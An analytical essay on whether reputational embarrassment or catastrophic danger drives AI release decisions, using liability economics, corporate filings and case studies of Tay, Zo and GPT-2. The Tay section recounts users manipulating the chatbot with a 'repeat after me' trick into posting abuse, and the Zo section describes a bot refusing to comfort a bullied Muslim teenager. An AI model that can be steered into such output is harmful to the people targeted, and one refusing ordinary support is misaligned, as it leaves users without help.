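# Does embarrassment or catastrophic risk decide whether AI models are released?

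## The claim and how to test it

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, decide whether to release each new model to the public, when, and with which abilities switched on. Before release, only the company's staff and some outside testers use the model, and they usually find faults. The company fixes some, accepts others, and occasionally withholds the whole model. The large developers say they withhold models they judge unsafe, and many have published policies that describe what would count as unsafe.

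Sceptics doubt that protecting the public has much to do with whether companies release AI models. They think companies hold back finished models because they fear bad press. On this view, executives will delay a chatbot that might insult a customer, but will ship one that might help somebody break into a power company's network, as long as nobody is likely to notice. A *gate* is any unresolved concern that keeps a company from releasing a model or feature, and the *operative* gate is the one that actually changes the decision, whatever reason the company gives. In these terms, sceptics claim that catastrophe is the stated gate but embarrassment is the operative one. Their claim bears on the argument in Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving the safety problems executives readily understand brings forward the arrival of advanced AI.

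The claim has three versions, which need very different evidence. The weak version, which few people would deny, is that reputation influences releases. One well-documented delay caused by fear of ridicule would establish it. The middle version is that reputation is usually decisive. This means that in most cases where a company held a model back, it would have released the model if the fault had been just as dangerous but unlikely to make the news. No single case can settle a claim about most cases, and outsiders have no complete list of the models that companies held back. The strong version is that danger never decides. One clear case would refute it if the company gave up something valuable because of what its model could do to other people, when it did not expect a scandal.

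### Embarrassing and dangerous problems

An *embarrassing* problem is a flaw that harms the developer mainly through bad press, ridicule or lost trust in its brand. A *dangerous* problem is a flaw or capability that could contribute to mass harm or loss of control, whether or not anyone notices it in advance.

If an image generator draws a rowing crew with missing arms and the picture spreads widely, the company looks foolish but nobody gets hurt. If a programming model becomes good at finding unknown security holes in hospital software, an attacker gains a great deal. Ordinary customers notice only a slightly better programming assistant, and the press may not report the danger for months, or ever. Both problems arise when a chatbot gives a reporter workable instructions for a chemical weapon and the story leads the news. The company then has two reasons to hold the model back, and outsiders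 can't tell from the delay which of them influenced the decision.

Many common examples involve both embarrassment and catastrophic risk. When asked which recognised problems actually block releases, Dai suggested "wokeness" at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and at most other companies a model that voices a desire for human extinction or helps terrorists on demand. Help with a bioweapon is dangerous and would also cause a scandal. A chatbot saying it wants humanity gone would bring bad publicity, but the remark is poor evidence of what the system could do.

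Other faults injure people but fall far short of mass harm, for example when a chatbot deepens one user's depression. Such a fault counts as an embarrassing problem if the developer's main loss is bad press, however badly the user suffered.

Company filings show that those two quantities can differ widely. Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents of harm involving AI with the filings that the companies concerned made before and after. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Two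 of the incidents involved Google in November 2024. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the type of risk in the first incident but not the second. Since the law directs these filings at investors, they are weak evidence about why companies release models, but they do show that a company can report the risks to itself fairly fully while reporting almost none of the risks to other people.

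### Holds, withdrawals and restricted releases

A *hold* is a decision not to release, made before the public has access. A *withdrawal* is the removal of a model or feature after the public has had access. In a *restricted release*, the company gives access only to selected users or turns off some abilities.

In most of the famous embarrassments, a company withdrew a product after a public outcry. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and Google paused Gemini's images of people. Fear of embarrassment hadn't blocked these releases, though people cite them as proof that embarrassment stops AI products. Each product had passed whatever checks the company ran before launch, so either nobody inside foresaw the scandal or somebody did and lost the argument. Evidence of what blocks a release, rather than what ends one, has to come from cases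 where a company held a model back, such as Google's long reluctance to offer its conversational model LaMDA to the public, and from what a company does at its next launch after a scandal.

Withdrawals can mislead in another way. One reader of Dai's essay commented that firms have rushed releases ever since software moved from discs to servers, because users can serve as testers and the firm can patch what they find. That policy is tolerable for harmless errors, such as rowers with too few arms, but bad for weapons advice, because a patch can't undo advice already given. It fails completely for a model that anyone can download and keep. A company that cared a lot about danger might therefore still accept some embarrassment at launch, and its record would show the same silly launches and hasty withdrawals.

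Holding back a model is also ambiguous, because the company's staff may go on training and using it while the public can't. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on release strategy, says the resulting gap between internal and public models might give defenders a head start against misuse, but the delay could backfire if public models later jumped in ability. Keeping a model internal removes nearly all of the risk of embarrassment but only part of the danger, since an accident can also start inside the company.

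### How "safety" came to mean both

*Brand safety* is an advertising term for keeping a company's advertisements away from content that would tarnish its name. Applied to AI, it means preventing outputs that damage the developer's name. The advertising version has drawn much the same complaint that sceptics now make about AI. ExchangeWire's *Brand Safety*, a trade-press article, objects that the rules covered what an advertisement appeared next to but not whether the platform itself acted safely, so good news outlets lost income while platforms with a record of real harm kept theirs.

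Preventing catastrophe is a different aim, but in AI it is also called "safety". *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, describes how this happened. Around 2015, people who feared that AI might cause human extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" and broadened it, partly to gain respectability, to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Reducing racial and gender bias later became a major goal of early safety work on language models. Political opponents then conflated safety with "wokeness", and some people in the field began calling their work "AI security".

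The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers often reserve the term "AI safety" for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. They argue that it should cover every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. Because their argument is based on harm, it doesn't support counting pure brand protection as safety.

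Companies' public language does little to show whether embarrassment or catastrophic risk decides a release. When a company announces a delay "for safety", for example, the word alone does not show which concern caused it. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 public documents on safety from three AI companies and found that they presented risk as expansive and urgent, but spread responsibility across companies, users and governments and left accountability unclear.

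The standard methods also serve both aims. In *red-teaming*, testers pose as malicious users and try to make the model misbehave. What they look for depends on the client. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *Enhanced AI Red Teaming with Brand Reputation Risk Detection* describes a commercial tool that checks for security and safety risks, endorsements of competitors, and "Brand Tarnishing Content".

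*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on human ratings. People compare the model's answers, the developer typically trains a second program to predict their preferences, and the developer then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that the method is useful because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), RLHF began as a safety technique and also made the products more useful. Raters can mark down a recipe for nerve gas as easily as a slur, but they can do much less about a skill that never appears in the answers they see.

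The closest thing to an explicit check on danger is a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. The developer names an ability in advance, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon, and sets a *capability threshold*, the level of that ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. It then tests new models against the threshold. OpenAI's thresholds include "High" and "Critical", while Anthropic uses numbered AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) describes these policies as the first plans for managing catastrophic risk that major AI companies made public, and calls for ways to hold developers to account when they rate a model as less dangerous than it is. Some of the policies are not only about catastrophe.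 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's emphasise risks in particular domains. It also finds that companies intend to update their policies periodically, which leaves them room to move a threshold as a model approaches it.

### Four tests

Outsiders rarely see the meeting at which a company decides. They can, however, put four questions to the events around it.

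One test is whether the company acted when it learned of the flaw or only when the public did. A developer worried about danger should act on its own test results, while one worried about embarrassment can ignore them until a journalist asks. It is hard to find out when the company knew. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, and *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that leading developers may keep some research private because it could bring bad press. The public record therefore overstates how often publicity came first, since it omits flaws that companies fixed quietly. Safety frameworks help because they state, before any scandal, which test result should lead to which action.

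The claim can be tested in cases where avoiding embarrassment and avoiding danger would lead to different decisions. If a company gives up revenue to hold back a hidden ability that few customers would have noticed, danger decided. Embarrassment decided if the company delays an image generator over the rowers but ships the hacking ability without safeguards. However, calling a model too dangerous to release can also be good publicity. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) notes that talk of existential risk helps companies' public relations by suggesting that their technology is powerful, and AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* treats such talk as a deliberate diversion from present harms. Withholding a model on these grounds is therefore stronger evidence that danger decided when the company loses more revenue by doing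 so.

If embarrassment decides whether models are released, a well-known company should wait longer than a start-up to release a similar model, because it has more reputation to lose. But a well-known company also has more users, and some harms grow with the number of users. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies, gives damage to users' mental health as a likely example. A well-known company that delays a release may therefore be protecting its reputation or its users, so the comparison is clearest between companies that would have reached audiences of similar size.

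One way to test the claim is to check whether a release follows a fix, or instead follows a rival's launch or fading attention. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Helen Toner, a former member of its board, offered a sensible standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than delay for a fixed period. Axios saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time. If a company releases a model unchanged the week after a competitor's launch, it was evidently willing to set aside its concern about the flaw.

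Such timing has one respectable defence. Some policies let a company judge its model's risk relative to rivals' models, reasoning that a second source of the same dangerous help adds little. GovAI doubts that companies have the information to make this comparison, and warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, could add up. The defence deserves some credit when the company wrote the exception into its policy beforehand and actually assessed the rival's model.

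All four tests assume that the company made the choice. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a commentary on reports from 2026, discusses a model that Anthropic pulled and another that OpenAI limited to a small group of customers, both in response to the US government. Restrictions like these are evidence of what officials wanted, but much weaker evidence of how the company ranks embarrassment and danger.

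### Too few dangerous models to stop

Before about 2025, few models were dangerous enough to stop, so even a company that blocked every dangerous model would have blocked almost none. The record up to 2024 contains plenty of scandals and very few models that a company stopped for fear of mass harm, but this doesn't show that danger has no effect on release decisions.

Suppose that companies would stop a dangerous model with probability *p*, independently each time, and that *n* such models came up for release. The chance that the record contains no stopped dangerous model is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one half and *n* is five, that chance is about 3%, so an empty record would be strong evidence that companies stop dangerous models less than half the time. If *n* is zero, the chance is 1 whatever the value of *p*, so an empty record gives no evidence about whether companies would stop a dangerous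 model.

The lack of holds in the early years is therefore not evidence for or against the strong version of the claim. Any early hold over feared danger does count against it, even if the model later proved harmless, because what matters is what the company believed when it decided. For the same reason, the few years since 2025 deserve more weight than the longer period before them, because companies now have models that their own tests rate as dangerous and stand to lose a lot of money by holding them back.

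## Why a company might weigh embarrassment above catastrophe

A company can put embarrassment ahead of catastrophe even if everyone who works there cares about human life. This can happen if its managers consider only the costs to the company and weigh each by how likely it is. Scandals are likely because a popular chatbot has millions of users, and some will try to make it say something awful. The screenshots appear within hours and carry the product's name. The company itself bears the cost, in lost customers and a lower share price.

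A company reasoning this way would give much less weight to a catastrophe. Any single release is unlikely to cause one. If a criminal used a chatbot to help build a weapon, investigators might need years to find out which model he used, and they would still have to show that he couldn't have built the weapon without it. Most of the victims would be people outside the company, and it could afford to compensate only a fraction of them.

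### The judgment-proof problem

A standard result in the economics of law is that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do ignore the part they can't pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls such people "judgment proof", meaning that a court could award damages against them that exceed everything they own. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 exactly like one that would cost $30,000, because either would take everything they have. In Shavell's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose only its $100 million.

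In the model behind this, *x* is the cost of the care a person takes, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, *L* is the harm an accident would do, and *y* is the person's assets, which are smaller than *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A person who must pay for any accident he causes, and who cares only about his average outcome, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. Each dollar of care saves him less than it saves society, so he takes too little, and if his assets are low enough he takes none.

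He will also take up too many risky activities. He goes ahead with an activity whenever its benefit *b* exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, but the activity is socially worthwhile only when *b* exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A company deciding whether to release a model faces the same choice.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company worth $100 billion has finished a model and would gain $500 million by releasing it now rather than after more work. Testers find a flaw with a 30% chance of causing a scandal that would cost the company $2 billion. The expected cost is 0.3 × $2 billion = $600 million, which is more than the gain, so the company holds the model back.

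Now suppose the testers find nothing embarrassing, but do find an ability that carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost to society is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion, twice what the company would gain. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. That is less than it would gain, so it releases the model.

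| Problem | Chance | Most the company can lose | Expected loss | Decision, with $500 million to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal, well-known company | 30% | $2 billion | $600 million | Hold |
| Scandal, start-up with a tenth of the brand at stake | 30% | $200 million | $60 million | Release |
| Disaster, well-known company | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | Release |
| Disaster, well-known company | 0.5% | $100 billion | $500 million | Either |
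| Disaster, well-known company | 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | Hold |

The company holds the model back once the chance of disaster passes 0.5%. If it were liable for the full trillion and able to pay, it would do so once the chance passed 0.05%. Between those figures, it releases the model only because it doesn't bear all the harm. But even a company that cares only about its own money holds the model back above 0.5%, so the incentive account doesn't support the strong version of the sceptics' claim, that danger never determines whether a model is released.

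The start-up's decision depends on how much it could gain. It releases because it has the same $500 million to gain and a much less valuable brand to lose. If a launch were worth only $50 million, the start-up wouldn't release either, because the scandal's expected cost is $60 million. The prediction that start-ups release sooner therefore holds best for a new company with few customers and a large market to gain.

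The disaster counts for even less if the company might not be blamed or would pay only years later. If investigators would trace it to the company only half the time, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1%. If the company would pay ten years later and its managers discount future money at 10% a year, the $100 billion counts as roughly $39 billion (dividing by 1.1 for each year), which by itself raises the threshold to about 1.3%.

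A model can also have both problems, in which case the expected losses total about $700 million and the company holds it back. If the company's engineers fix only the embarrassing flaw, the expected loss falls to $100 million and the company releases the model with the dangerous ability intact.

The example makes two questionable simplifications. Managers can estimate the chance of a scandal from past launches, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to help them tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, and a company that wants to launch can easily settle on the lower figure. The example therefore makes companies look better than it should. But it may also understate their caution, because it treats a small chance of ruin as no worse than losing the average amount for certain. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies may see it that way, but a founder whose whole fortune is in one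 company probably doesn't.

### What companies tell investors

If the account is right, companies should see AI largely as a threat to their reputations, and their annual filings offer some support for this. The Conference Board, a research organisation whose members are businesses, counted the AI risks in filings that S&P 500 companies had made by 15 August 2025 (*7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, 2025). It found that 72% of the companies reported AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. The most common risk was damage to reputation, reported by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%.

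The reputational risks in the filings are mostly ordinary business problems. Forty-five companies feared for their reputation if an AI project failed to deliver, 42 if a tool that customers use made mistakes, and 24 if they mishandled private data. The filings also support the point about speed. The Conference Board notes that companies say reputational damage can come quickly, while they describe legal risk as a "longer-tail" problem.

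More companies are disclosing AI risks. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, puts the share of S&P 500 companies doing so at 58% for 2024, and a later count in PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) puts it at 83% for 2025. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 US companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Reputation may not be the risk companies mention most, however. When they hand-sorted 444 sentences from 50 of the companies, including the ten largest listed technology firms, legal and competitive risks came up most often, ahead of reputational ones.

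Researchers disagree partly because they counted different things as reputational risks. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes reputation in US filings as an "umbrella category" that includes privacy lapses, inaccurate answers and bias. The report mainly covers the filings of large European companies, where cybersecurity came first. It also calls reputation a "transmission channel" because a technical error or a biased decision becomes expensive once customers and regulators lose trust. A company that reports a reputational risk may therefore be describing how a real harm would affect its finances.

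Companies also write these passages defensively, as The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) points out. Most S&P 500 companies buy AI or build it into their products, and never have to decide whether to release a model that could help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic told investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and may fail to spot abilities that it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It filed the prospectus for its sale of shares on 26 October 2026, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gave 16 November as the reported listing date. Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway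 AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's statement that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

A prospectus covers losses to shareholders, so Anthropic had to describe these dangers as damage to its business. It wrote that if its models improve too fast for adequate safeguards, the result could be more "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Securities law requires this framing even from a company that cares about the victims, so the wording doesn't show that Anthropic cares only about its reputation.

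In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi suspects that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the prospectus understates how much weight Anthropic gives to danger in its decisions.

### Share prices after failures

The example assumed that a scandal would cost $2 billion, or 2% of the company's value. If the chance of a scandal is 30%, the company would withhold the model only if the scandal would cost more than about $1.7 billion. A modest overestimate of the cost could therefore reverse the decision, and research on share prices hasn't narrowed the range of plausible costs.

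Researchers usually measure such costs with an event study. They use the market's movement to estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the event, subtract that from the actual movement, and add up the differences over the days around the event. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) used this method on five US financial companies that had suffered AI incidents and found an average loss of 21.04%. Shares across the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, one already in trouble could account for much of the average. The companies were also users of AI in a business that depends on customers trusting them with money, so the figure is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would lose over a rude chatbot.

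Research on cyberattacks, which covers many more cases, shows how fragile such results can be. Share prices swing more widely around bad news, and companies' shares tend to move together, so chance movements can look like the effect of an event. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint covering 2012 to 2022, corrects for both problems and finds no statistically significant loss across the market.

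Extreme attacks may be different. The Conference Board reports that companies hit by one did worse than expected by about 8.9% over the following year and 14% over two years, and that the two-year figure is statistically significant. If AI failures follow the same pattern, investors forgive most embarrassments but punish serious failures, which would weaken the case that embarrassment matters more to a company than catastrophe.

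Most bad press about AI may go unanswered. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents in a public database and 4,743 reports about them. Only 48 of the incidents, or 5%, were tagged as having drawn a response from the developer or anyone else. The database surely misses some responses, particularly private ones. Still, scandals that cost billions are probably rare. A company may be wrong to fear every bad headline, but its decision to release a model depends on what its managers expect.

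### Disasters that would ruin the company

Fear for its brand may not be enough to stop a company from releasing a model that could cause a disaster. In the worked example, the company would lose everything in a disaster, including its brand, but it still releases the model because a 0.1% chance of ruin costs it less on average than waiting.

The objection is stronger for a very rich company. The New Republic reports estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic's value. The owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion could lose the full trillion in the example, so at 0.1% their expected loss would be $1 billion, the same as society's, and they would hold the model back. Their interests would differ from society's again if the stakes grew. With $5 billion to gain and a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the owners' expected loss would be $1.5 billion, compared with $10 billion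 for society, and they would release the model.

Victims could collect much less than these values suggest, because the share price would collapse as the claims came in. Zvi estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. And no court could make a company pay for a disaster that killed nearly everyone.

Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any developer's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But its own caution partly benefits those rivals, and even a careful developer can be hurt by another company's accident.

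### Founders and staff who care about danger

Managers in this economic model need not ignore harm to strangers. In the example, the company bears $100 billion of the trillion-dollar disaster and other people bear $900 billion, so a 0.1% chance of disaster gives other people an expected loss of $900 million. Waiting costs the company $400 million more than its own expected loss. Its managers will therefore delay the release if they count each dollar of harm to others as at least 44 cents of the company's own losses. If the chance is 0.4%, about 3 cents is enough. Moderate concern for other people can therefore change a close decision, and many more decisions if the managers believe the disaster might be far larger than a trillion dollars.

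Whether concern about catastrophe affects a release depends on who controls the company. Zvi reads the prospectus as giving Anthropic's founders lasting control through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a formal role in running the company. This arrangement would make it hard for outside shareholders to force a faster launch, but it would also protect founders who had stopped caring about catastrophe.

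Competition can also keep a company from acting on good intentions. Zvi reports that Anthropic does not plan to slow down by itself and thinks the whole industry has to slow down. The example shows why this position could be sincere. Much of the $500 million may be business that rivals would take while the company waited. If they all waited, delay might cost the company only $80 million. That is less than its own $100 million expected loss from the disaster, so it would delay the release even if it had no concern for strangers.

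### Liability and regulation

Courts can make danger expensive for a company, and the effect depends on the legal rule they use. Under strict liability a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose a precaution costing $80 million would halve the 0.1% chance of disaster. This would save society $500 million on average, but under strict liability it would save the company only $50 million, so the company wouldn't take the precaution. Under negligence, if a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would save the company its whole expected liability of $100 million, so the company would take it. But the company would then owe nothing for the remaining risk, so it would still release too readily.

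Companies with limited assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards the $70,000 that the person could never have paid anyway. A government can make insurance compulsory, which works if insurers can observe how careful each customer is and charge accordingly. If they can't, full insurance removes the customer's reason to take any care. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that a rule allowing only companies with large assets to take part can shut out small companies that ought to be allowed in. In AI, such a rule would favour the largest developers.

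Regulators can fine a company before anyone gets hurt, so even a remote danger can carry a likely and prompt cost. If the company in the example faced a 10% chance that an inspector would find its safeguards inadequate and fine it $5 billion, its expected loss would rise by $500 million and it would hold back the model. Fines under the EU's AI Act can already reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Conference Board.

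Regulators have also changed release plans. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and Meta said it would not offer some of its AI products in the EU because the rules were uncertain. Meta's reason was legal uncertainty, which fits neither embarrassment nor catastrophe well. But both cases arose from rules on data and products, and neither shows that a regulator could recognise a catastrophic ability in time. Shavell makes the general point that the quality of safety rules is limited by the regulator's ability to write them.

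### When concern for reputation produces caution

The sceptics' claim assumes that a company worried about its reputation will neglect danger. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, gives a reason to doubt this in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Her refusal made the agency famous for protecting the public, and in 1962 Congress gave it greater powers over new drugs.

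Carpenter argues that the FDA's power over a much richer industry rested largely on this reputation, and that its officials worked hard to protect it. Approving a drug that later killed people would have been a visible mistake that was clearly the agency's and hard to undo. Concern for reputation therefore made officials demand better evidence of safety. When Google's managers cited "reputational risk" as a reason to hold back LaMDA, they may also have had real harm in mind as well as ridicule.

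The comparison with AI companies is imperfect because the FDA earns no profit from the drugs it approves, while a developer gives up revenue every week it waits. The FDA also answers to doctors and scientists who can judge whether a drug is dangerous. Still, its caution depended partly on attention from patients and the press. In a 2002 article, Carpenter found that it approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient groups and more press coverage.

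For an AI developer, outside testers, governments and large business customers would play the role of those doctors and scientists. If they check models for dangerous abilities and would stop trusting a company that carelessly released a dangerous model, the company has a reputational reason to hold such a model back, even if newspapers would never have noticed the danger. The sceptics would then be right that reputation decides whether a model is released, but wrong to conclude that this leaves the public unprotected. Reputation would still not protect the public from a danger that neither these experts nor the press can detect.

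## 2016 to 2021: Microsoft's Tay and OpenAI's GPT-2

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down about 16 hours later because it was posting racist abuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and declined to release the full version because people might misuse it. Tay humiliated Microsoft but had almost no capacity for mass harm, whereas OpenAI held GPT-2 back before it had embarrassed anyone.

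### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, when it launched Tay. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology published two days after the launch, Microsoft Research corporate vice president Peter Lee wrote that some 40 million people used XiaoIce. People often turned to it after losing a job or a partner, according to an account quoted by Santa Clara University. Lee wrote that Microsoft wanted to know whether a similar bot would appeal to people in a very different culture. It built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24.

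Microsoft could learn little from XiaoIce's record about what would happen on Twitter. XiaoIce had learned from users of a heavily censored internet, and Fortune (2016) pointed out that local watchdogs would probably have shut down anyone who tried to draw it into offensive talk.

Microsoft had prepared for abuse. Lee wrote that his team had built in filters, run studies with varied groups of users, and stress-tested the bot. Tay also had bland stock answers for some contentious subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, a Black man killed by a New York police officer in 2014. The company had therefore considered the risk of embarrassment before the launch and believed it had dealt with that risk.

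Lee blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness his team had overlooked, but he did not describe the weakness. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that anyone could tweet "repeat after me" at Tay and it would post whatever came next. Copying doesn't explain every offensive post, because some of the worst were replies to ordinary questions. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, but outsiders never learned how much of the abuse came from this learning and how much from copying.

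Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft removed it, about 100 a minute, which was far too many for staff to read before they appeared. Lee apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", accepted responsibility for not foreseeing them, and said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious users. A week later Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, and Microsoft took it down permanently.

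If Lee's account is right, Microsoft acted only after the public had seen the flaw because it hadn't known about it earlier, so Tay is not an example of a company ignoring a known problem until the press noticed. Tay also doesn't show how much money a company would give up to avoid embarrassment, because it was a free experiment and closing it cost Microsoft almost no revenue.

### Zo's forbidden subjects

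Microsoft's next launch is better evidence of what embarrassment can block. In December 2016, about nine months after Tay, Microsoft released another English-language chatbot, Zo. It started on Kik, a messaging app where conversations were mostly private, rather than on Twitter, and it refused to discuss politics and religion.

Zo's refusals were crude. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz in 2018 that Zo replied sympathetically when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied, but said it had no interest in chatting about religion when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim. This rule left a Muslim teenager looking for comfort worse off, but it made Microsoft less likely to see an offensive reply in the news.

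The rule didn't work reliably. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent. Microsoft kept Zo running until 2019. One offensive remark in a private chat evidently wasn't enough to make Microsoft end the product, though it had shut down Tay within a day over thousands of public ones.

Tay and Zo support the weak version of the sceptics' claim, that reputation influences releases. After Tay, Microsoft changed where it launched its next chatbot, Zo, and what the bot would talk about. But neither bot could have contributed much to a catastrophe, so neither case shows how Microsoft would have weighed embarrassment against the risk of catastrophe.

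### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, which it learned to do from 40 gigabytes of web text. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT-1. It can continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, though longer passages often lapse into nonsense.

In *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, OpenAI said that people might use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. It released a small version of GPT-2 but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headlines. OpenAI wrote more mildly that it had "concerns about malicious applications" and was trying "an experiment in responsible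 disclosure" (quoted in Shibuya, 2022, *GPT-2*). It promised to discuss the policy publicly again in six months.

In May OpenAI replaced the hold with a *staged release*, in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model and studies the effects of each before publishing the next. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) gives the dates and sizes.

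| Month in 2019 | Size released (parameters) | What OpenAI published or arranged alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and the first explanation of the hold |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from the larger models and a basic tool for detecting GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models privately, and early results from outside researchers |
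| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detection tool |

Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for people planning to misuse the model. It found people discussing misuse but no sign that they had the skill or resources to carry it out. It attributed their interest to press coverage of GPT-2, so announcing the hold had drawn some of them to the model. Skilled groups, such as those working for governments, were harder to observe. OpenAI called Tay a "canonical example" of misuse by people with little skill.

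Four outside institutions also studied the model. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed its text. In early results that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure overstates how convincing GPT-2 was by itself. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could recognise its text.

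### What changed by November

OpenAI released the full model in November although it had found no dependable defence against misuse. Its new detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August the company had said a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy is larger than it sounds. Suppose a website has 10,000 articles, 1% of them machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of article would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 that people wrote, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged articles. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 correctly and about 10 wrongly.

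OpenAI also justified releasing the full model by saying that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and that the model was barely more convincing than the one already public. In Cornell's survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. This reasoning compares each model only with the one before. The larger increase, 0.65 points, came in August, when OpenAI released the 774-million version while saying that research on credibility made it more cautious. A developer that judges every release this way can accept a large total risk in small steps, as GovAI warned about comparisons between rivals.

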